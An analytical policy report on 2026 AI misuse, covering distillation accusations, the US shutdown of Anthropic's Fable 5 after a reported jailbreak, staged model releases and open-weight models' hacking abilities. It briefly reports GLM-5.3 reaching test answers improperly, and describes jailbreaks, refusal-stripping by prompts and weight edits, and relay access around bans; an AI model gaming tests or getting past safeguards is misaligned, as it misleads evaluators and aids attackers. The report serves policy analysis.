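Two other cases connect distillation with the wider relay trade. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up a relay through a shell company, probably to collect such conversations. Qian had earlier called the sale of relay logs plausible but unverified.

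### What the accused companies say

Moonshot declined to comment on the September accusations, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry has said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation have "no factual or legal basis". Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* when it published Chen and Zhang's (2026) article on the June letter, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. Three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime.

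Silence is weak evidence either way. NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches* reports that Chinese authorities are investigating both companies over one part of the matter, the handling of their customers' data. The report relies on another outlet's account, and an investigation does not establish wrongdoing.

Anthropic is well placed to see who is copying its model, because the requests it receives can contain a company's internal code. But outsiders cannot check its published conclusions and examples against the traffic. Anthropic also has something to gain, since a copied model competes with its own, and in a June letter it asked Congress to penalise the laboratories and close loopholes in the chip rules.

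The US government's accusation that Moonshot used Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3 looks weaker. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made it in July 2026. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, reports that experts doubted Fable could have been K3's main source, since Moonshot unveiled K3 only weeks after Fable's release. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, cites researchers who pointed to a lack of evidence and credited K3's technical innovations. Anthropic's September account describes the campaigns as aimed at its Opus models, so it is better evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude than that it used Fable.

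### Counting misuse that nobody caught

Anthropic's count of 832 banned accounts covers only the offenders it caught in a year. Without knowing how many it missed, nobody can say whether a higher count next time would mean more offenders or better detection. Estimates of chip smuggling have the same weakness, but analysts have at least tried to estimate a range for the share of smuggling that investigators detect.

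Anthropic came closer to measuring how common misuse is when it searched 30 days of activity that it could link to institutions of adversarial states. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is evidence that a suspicious affiliation usually does not mean dangerous work, but the search could not include institutions that had hidden their identity well.

The counts also show little about what banned users did next. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different models at different stages of their work. Zhipu reportedly gave up on extracting Fable's cybersecurity abilities and switched to Opus 4.6 and another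 American company's model because its staff judged those models' safeguards weaker.

Moving a user to a weaker model can still reduce harm. One researcher in a barred region spent weeks using Claude to plan early-stage research on how bird flu viruses adapt to mammals, exchanging thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's least capable models. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help, and credits its classifiers with keeping the researcher off the stronger ones. Blocking the stronger models doesn't reduce harm if the user switches to an equally capable model from a less careful company.

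The simplest way for outside auditors to supply the missing numbers would be to review a random sample of sessions. If one session in 10,000 were malicious, a sample of 200,000 would contain about 20, enough to place the true rate between roughly 0.6 and 1.5 per 10,000. The auditors would have to review sessions that the provider's filters had passed as well as those they had flagged, or their estimate would leave out malicious sessions that the filters had missed.

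Auditors could also compare the lists of offenders that different companies have caught, as biologists do when they estimate an animal population by catching it twice. Suppose one provider has caught 800 groups and another 500, with 100 on both lists. The first provider has then caught 100 of the second's 500, or 20%. If that share holds for all groups, there are about 4,000:

total groups = 800 × 500 ÷ 100 = 4,000

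The formula assumes that the companies catch offenders independently and that every group uses both services. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts, which would make their lists overlap more and the estimate too low. Groups that use only one service would make the estimate too high.

Auditors could measure detection by buying access through relays, imitating known offenders with harmless targets and recording how long each account stayed active. They could also compare the price and availability of relays before and after a large wave of bans to see whether the bans had made access harder. Neither method would cover customers whose content a provider does not keep, and the biology platform had sent its users' requests through a service of that kind.

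## Two government interventions of June 2026: Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Providers normally decide when to close an account or withdraw a model, but in June 2026 the US government intervened in such decisions twice. It ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led the company to shut off both models for everyone. It also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers first.

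### Four days in June

Anthropic released its two models on Tuesday 9 June. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order giving agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process for testing the strongest models, so no process existed yet. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the release several times and that nobody had objected.

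Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier dispute in which Anthropic wanted to bar the Pentagon from using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. It also cites *Washington Post* reporting that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use the Mythos model, and that Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

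Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards soon after the release and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's best models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

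On Friday, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", which it did not explain. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access to both models. Its other models stayed online.

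### The legal tool

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for certain exports. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such letters avoid the delay of publishing a draft rule and inviting comments, and that the bureau had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. The restriction also covered foreign persons inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawful permanent residents were exempt.

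The letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern a factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to extend the licence requirement to every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

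It is also doubtful that answering a prompt counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users see only the model's reply, never its weights or source code. The Commerce Department could argue that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to release. But the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau also treated remote use of software as something other than an export.

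Rozenshtein considers three things that export rules might cover: the model's weights, its individual answers, and access itself. The weights fit best, but they never leave Anthropic's computers, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem. Individual answers might count as controlled technology if they helped somebody build tools for cyberattacks. That would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. Access itself is the weakest basis for control, a gap the Remote Access Security Act is meant to close.

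Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which removed much of the practical need for a ruling.

### What Amazon had found

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

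By the end of June, Anthropic had reviewed the report with Amazon and the government. Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Many of them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested, at least eight, could produce the exploit demonstration. Because anyone can download Kimi K2.7, withdrawing Fable 5 could not make this ability unavailable.

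Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Her view deserves some weight, although she signed an open letter against the ban.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the demonstrated tasks added almost no marginal risk, but weaker evidence about the bypass, because a technique that works on a harmless task might also work on a dangerous one. Anthropic named the models it compared but did not publish its prompts or the number of attempts, and it had a strong commercial interest in the result.

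### The government's reasons

Officials worried about what else the bypass might give access to. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, made this argument most fully in public, and Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises it. He said that a trusted partner had got past the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, and that a bypass that made a cyberweapon usable was hard to call anything but serious. According to Sacks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and the administration then acted "reluctantly".

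Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so a complete bypass would have been serious. The best public evidence that one was possible came from the UK AI Security Institute. The Stack's *Anthropic forced to switch off new models by abrupt export control* quotes the institute's Xander Davies, who wrote on release day that his team had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak". The team had got harmful answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days of testing, its technique sometimes worked for harmful tasks in which the model used tools over several steps. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but it suggests that the safeguards were closer to being fully bypassed than the statement implied. It is unclear whether the institute's work influenced the US government.

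Administration officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company had brushed off their concerns even though it knew this release would be the first test of the new executive order. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the company also says the government explicitly approved the release. The two accounts contradict each other on whether Anthropic refused, and the calls were private.

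Concern about Chinese access may also have been a reason. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one person familiar with the matter who said that the White House suspected a China-linked group had reached Mythos. Anthropic said that officials never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. The suspicion was plausible, since outsiders had gained unauthorised access to the restricted model in April using information from a data breach. However, a leak from a Mythos customer would explain restricting Mythos but not withdrawing Fable 5.

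In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he credited such assessments to CAISI, the department's testing body. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter, as they would a licence application, because the rules did not require it. His account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI considered the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, though CAISI may have reached that view only after the order.

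### The open letter

On Sunday 14 June, security experts led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, asked the government to reverse the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported over 40 signatories that evening, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, and the number later passed 100. The signatories argued that the reported bypass allowed only a review of code for flaws, which other models could also do, and that the ban took the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. Stamos said Fable 5 could produce a "proof of concept" for a flaw, which helps both attackers and defenders, but only the Mythos models could turn one into a complete automated attack.

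SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quotes the signatories as calling models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If other models are nearly as good, blocking Fable 5 would hinder attackers and defenders only slightly, which weakens the arguments both for and against blocking it.

Mozilla's experience with its Firefox browser suggests that the better model does matter. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla's team used an early version of Mythos to identify 271 vulnerabilities fixed in one release. Earlier work with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had helped find 22 security-sensitive bugs. The two figures may reflect different amounts of effort, and Fable 5's filters would have blocked some of this work. Organisations with access to Mythos 5, which the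 order also covered, probably lost more than Fable 5's users did.

### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could get around, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations. It had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, presumably because the government could examine its short list of customers, whereas Fable 5 was open to the public. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that the exemption covered the listed organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. In effect, the government now approved these users by employer rather than by nationality. Lutnick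 kept the right to change the list at any time.

He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Anthropic also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, provide computing power for official testing and monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock.

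The classifier probably adds little protection against the specific tasks that Amazon demonstrated. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the same exploit in Anthropic's tests. Opus has filters too, but an attacker could download Kimi K2.7 instead. The classifier is more useful if the technique could have been extended to tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do, but Anthropic says it found no sign of that.

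### GPT-5.6 and the approved partners

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the Fable order.

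OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company sent the government customer names and received feedback on them. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but said it should not become the long-term default.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, did not reach OpenAI's most dangerous category for cybersecurity in the company's own tests. It found the beginnings of an exploit in the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working one. OpenAI had spent 700,000 GPU hours attacking its own safeguards, or about a month on 1,000 chips, and planned two more weeks of testing by people before the general launch. Part of the delay may therefore have done little harm, because it overlapped with testing OpenAI already intended to do.

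OpenAI opened the model to the public in July, after CAISI had tested it with the company's experts on hand in Washington. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* quotes a White House official denying any approval: "No such permission is required or granted." This may be legally correct, since no law required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI agreed to wait about two weeks after the government had forced a competitor to withdraw its best models, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

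| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Three days after release | Before general release |
| Instrument | Export licence requirement | Request from two White House offices |
| Main reason given | A jailbreak and Anthropic's response to it | Hacking ability similar to Mythos |
| Access during the restriction | Nobody for two weeks, then approved organisations for Mythos 5 only | Approved partners |
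| End of the restriction | 30 June, after a new classifier and further promises | July, after official testing |

### The executive order and what followed

Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), describes a process much closer to OpenAI's case than to Anthropic's. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Trump specified that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

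The Fable letter imposed a licence requirement anyway, under separate export law. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the voluntary process. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result a "backdoor licensing regime". Companies therefore have a strong incentive to volunteer, but no published standard for judging whether a model is safe enough to release.

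The framework of August 2026 did not supply one. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time but did not publish it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Sources described its contents to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and it defines neither term clearly. Excluding open models makes some sense for a voluntary arrangement with American companies, but it means that the framework would not have covered Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Amazon's result.

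On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord on safety. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists commitments to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". In early October he announced a task force, which is due to report in about February 2027 on the risks and opportunities of AI.

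Meanwhile the testing centre has become less independent. *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story carried by América TeVé, reports that the centre's officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its safety reports. Its tests preceded the return of Fable 5 and the launch of GPT-5.6, and without published reports outsiders have little way to check whether either decision was sound.

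### Speed and precision

The government acted quickly against Fable 5, with little more than a day between Jassy's call and the shutdown. It could not have recalled a downloadable model in this way. Restoring access took 18 days, mostly because the two sides had no agreed test for when the model was safe again.

Even so, Fable 5 had been public for three days, so Anthropic could have searched its stored records for Amazon's technique and counted the accounts that tried it on real targets. That count would have been much better evidence of the danger than a demonstration by researchers, although it would have missed attackers who disguised their work well.

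The order was very imprecise. Its legal basis was the risk from a few countries' military intelligence services, but Anthropic says the shutdown withdrew a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Peter Swire, a law and cybersecurity expert at Georgia Tech, thinks the administration wanted to block everyone and used export law because it was available. If he is right, the order was broad on purpose, and better identity checks would not have changed much.

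If the aim was to exclude foreigners, ordinary logins could not have done it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that many requests arrive through an employer's internal tools, automated agents or another company's software. The provider may see only one API key for a thousand people of many nationalities. Even if the provider had checked every passport, a foreign intelligence service could still have used a relay or an American's stolen key, while the British testers who had found weaknesses in Fable 5 could not have helped to fix them.

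Approving organisations by name was more practical, and both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 reached their first users this way. It suits a model with a few hundred customers much better than one for the general public. It also depends on each organisation controlling its own staff and credentials, and the outsiders who gained access to Mythos in April got around that kind of control.

### The effect on attackers

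Neither case directly shows what attackers lost. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. An attacker who wanted only what Amazon had demonstrated could have switched to GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 the same evening. An attacker with a stronger, secret jailbreak would have lost access to Mythos-level abilities for 18 days, but there is no public evidence that anyone had one.

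The GPT-5.6 restriction may have done more, because it withheld a new ability before attackers had tried it. During those weeks, approved partners could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems, which is the kind of adaptation buffer Toner recommends. How much they repaired and how many partners there were at each stage are unknown.

Two cases are also too few to separate the effect of one choice from another. They differ in the company, the legal instrument, the timing and relations with the White House, and the government left no similar model alone during the same weeks. An intervention that prevented a serious attack would look much the same from outside as one that prevented nothing. The clearest evidence would be a count of the flaws that approved partners found with GPT-5.6 and fixed before July, and how many of those attackers were already exploiting.

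## Comparisons of closed and downloadable models over time

A restriction such as the one on GPT-5.6 can limit access to an ability only until somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Estimates of this delay range from about two months to about ten, mostly because researchers test different things and use different criteria for when a downloadable model has caught up.

### Counting the months

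*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which scores models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, it measures the time between the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had come out by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

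For 64 days, therefore, people could get abilities at that level only from a company's own service. The 93-day figure is for slightly greater abilities and is still rising, because nobody can download a model that has them yet. By the same method, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind on the day of its release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

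Using its own index, Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months between closed and downloadable models since January 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates a gap of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

The gap between closed and downloadable models has narrowed unevenly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it was widest, at 9.8 months, when DeepSeek V3 came out in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out. One strong release can close months of the gap, so the average gap is a poor guide to how long any particular ability will stay restricted to closed models.

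In cybersecurity the gap looks wider. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a version of Epoch AI's index built from about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write a working exploit. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai). It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The six to seven months are counted from those releases to October. Zhipu published the weights around the end of August, so counting to that date, as Raschka does, puts the gap nearer five months.

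The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on the institute's own tests, which include 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and several simulated company networks that a model must attack from start to finish. On the short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the longer gap as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It had previously measured gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

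The most direct comparison measures an ability that Anthropic had withheld from the public. In April 2026, it gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because the model could build complete exploits by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues later tested GLM-5.3, a downloadable model, for Anthropic (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 exploited flaws in the Chrome browser's engine in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. On this test, a model with similar ability was available to download less than five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

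| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it roughly matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |
| Hacking index (Lee and Barry) | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months by October |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
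| Chrome exploits (Fasano and colleagues) | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | Less than 5 months |

### Why the scores can mislead

Benchmarks may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model reached some correct answers improperly in a test by the security company Irregular.

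Real misuse also takes more than solving isolated problems. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks from Epoch AI's office work. The simulated networks in AISI's tests have no defenders to notice an intruder. Raschka's dates leave out private models, which may have reached the same scores earlier. When a company restricts an ability from the beginning, the true gap is longer than the gap between public releases.

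The gap between closed and downloadable models matters less to an attacker because he needs only a model good enough for his target and can make more attempts with a cheaper one. The evaluation company Vals had models try to break into two simulated corporate networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of WIRED's reporting, says that a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives and a downloadable DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder network, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model 21. A DeepSeek run cost $2 to $3 and an OpenAI run $17 to $46, so an attacker could make at least five attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with OpenAI.

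AISI did not try to maximize the open-weight models' performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The benchmarks also compare models that do not refuse the tasks. A criminal with an ordinary account faces the closed model's filters, so the performance he gets may be well below the model's score.

### What it costs to run one

The hardware for a large open-weight model is expensive to buy but fairly cheap to rent for a short time. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Stored in one byte each, a common form of compression, they take up 320 gigabytes. Four H100 chips have exactly that much memory, which leaves no room for the text the model is working on, so the user needs at least five. Cloud companies usually rent them in servers of eight. At the $5.60 per chip-hour that Sastry and colleagues assumed in 2024:

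8 chips × $5.60 = $44.80 an hour, or about $32,700 a month

A single job can cost much less through an API than on a server. Kumari describes a test in which the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working Chrome exploit in eight hours, for $20.40 at Zhipu's API prices. An eight-chip server would cost $358 for the same period. The server could do many other jobs at the same time, but somebody with only one job would save money by sending it to a company that hosts the model. That company could see and filter the requests, so some misuse of downloadable models still passes through an API.

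The largest models need more chips. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 20 H100s. Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 chips, which would cost about $260,000 a month at the same price per chip. Export controls would hardly affect a criminal group that could pay this, since even 64 of Nvidia's newer B300s are less than a third of the number that triggers the American rule on remote access.

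Smaller models soon catch up with older large ones. Willison noted in August 2026 that Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion weights, scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, one point behind GLM-5.2, a model with 753 billion weights that had come out two months earlier. At two bytes per weight, Qwen fits on a single H100. Mozilla's September report gives 40 as the top score for a model that runs on one chip, so it may have left Qwen out. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in August 2025 that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware in a year or less.

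Running costs have also fallen. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* cites Mozilla's estimate that the price of output as good as GPT-4's fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, halving roughly every six months. Models run on laptops remain limited, however. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 4, run on a laptop, was reliable for routine jobs, such as extracting data from sentences, but error-prone in jobs that required precision.

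### What happens to safeguards after release

Once a model's weights are public, the main safeguard left is its training to refuse harmful requests, and some models have little such training. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

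Zhipu took more care with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that in Anthropic's tests, the unmodified GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models. But one simple deceptive prompt worked 64% of the time, and another technique that left the weights unchanged worked 92% of the time. When Anthropic's researchers edited the weights, the refusal rate dropped to 6% for GLM-5.3 and 14% for the Flash version. The edited model kept most of its normal abilities.

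Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in these results, but AISI had a similar experience with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The model occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again. The $200 experiment on Llama 2 had shown the same weakness years earlier. The two-week delay gave Zhipu's security partners time to prepare, but it evidently did not produce lasting refusals.

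A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models on text from which they had filtered out material relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. They could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so they would help someone who already has the right documents more than a novice without them. The UK institute's work on protein models gave less reason to expect filtering to survive retraining.

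Filtering would be harder to apply to hacking, because writing an exploit requires much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming. A model without enough of that knowledge to attack software might also be bad at repairing it.

Another approach is to train the weights so that later changes do not remove the safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reported protection that lasted through hundreds of steps of retraining. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined this and similar work in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that modest changes to the attack could defeat protections that had looked durable, and an attacker with a private copy of the weights can try as many changes as he likes.

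### Documented use by criminals and spies

Investigators have documented only a small amount of malicious use of open-weight models. In June 2025, the security company Cato Networks described two chatbots sold to criminals under the name WormGPT. One was built on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the other on Grok, a closed model. In July, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported on LameHug, malware aimed at the country's security and defence bodies. It sent requests to Qwen 2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, which wrote the commands that the malware ran on victims' computers. The team linked LameHug, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that works for Russian military intelligence.

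The LameHug malware used a copy of Qwen hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so Hugging Face could have cut off its access. Axios also mentions an attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. This is weak evidence about open-weight models, because an open-source agent can also run on a closed model.

The small number of known cases is poor evidence of how common criminal use of downloaded models is. Anthropic can search 30 days of its customers' requests, but nobody holds records for a model on a private server. Investigators learn of its use only if they seize the machine or find traces in malware. However, criminals who can buy stolen access to a stronger closed model at a 70% to 90% discount have less reason to run a weaker one. Better enforcement by API providers could therefore push more of them towards downloaded models, where their activity would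 be harder to detect.

### Whether a few months are enough

AISI treats the gap as preparation time for defenders, much like Toner's adaptation buffer. Project Glasswing is the main evidence that defenders use this time. Fasano and colleagues report that its members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A study, summarised in a post that Mediafax reproduces, compared 13 of the participating companies with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not take part. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws than would otherwise have been expected. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the gain was only about 40%, which is probably the fairer estimate because those firms are more like the participants. Both figures cover disclosed flaws, which can remain on users' computers for months.

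Security fixes can help attackers. Mozilla publishes the code of a Firefox fix before the update reaches users, and anyone who reads it can work out what was wrong. In a controlled test, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, which built working exploits for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each, enough to rent the eight-chip server for 22 hours. Firefox has over 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Restricting a model therefore helps little if attackers can study a fix before it reaches users.

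In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same gap, arguing in June that downloadable models were so close to the frontier that governments could no longer confine powerful hacking abilities to people with good intentions. His claim was slightly premature. GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model for hacking, failed all 100 tasks in Anthropic's internal test of taking control of a program, and CAISI judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Two months later, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% of those tasks, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview.

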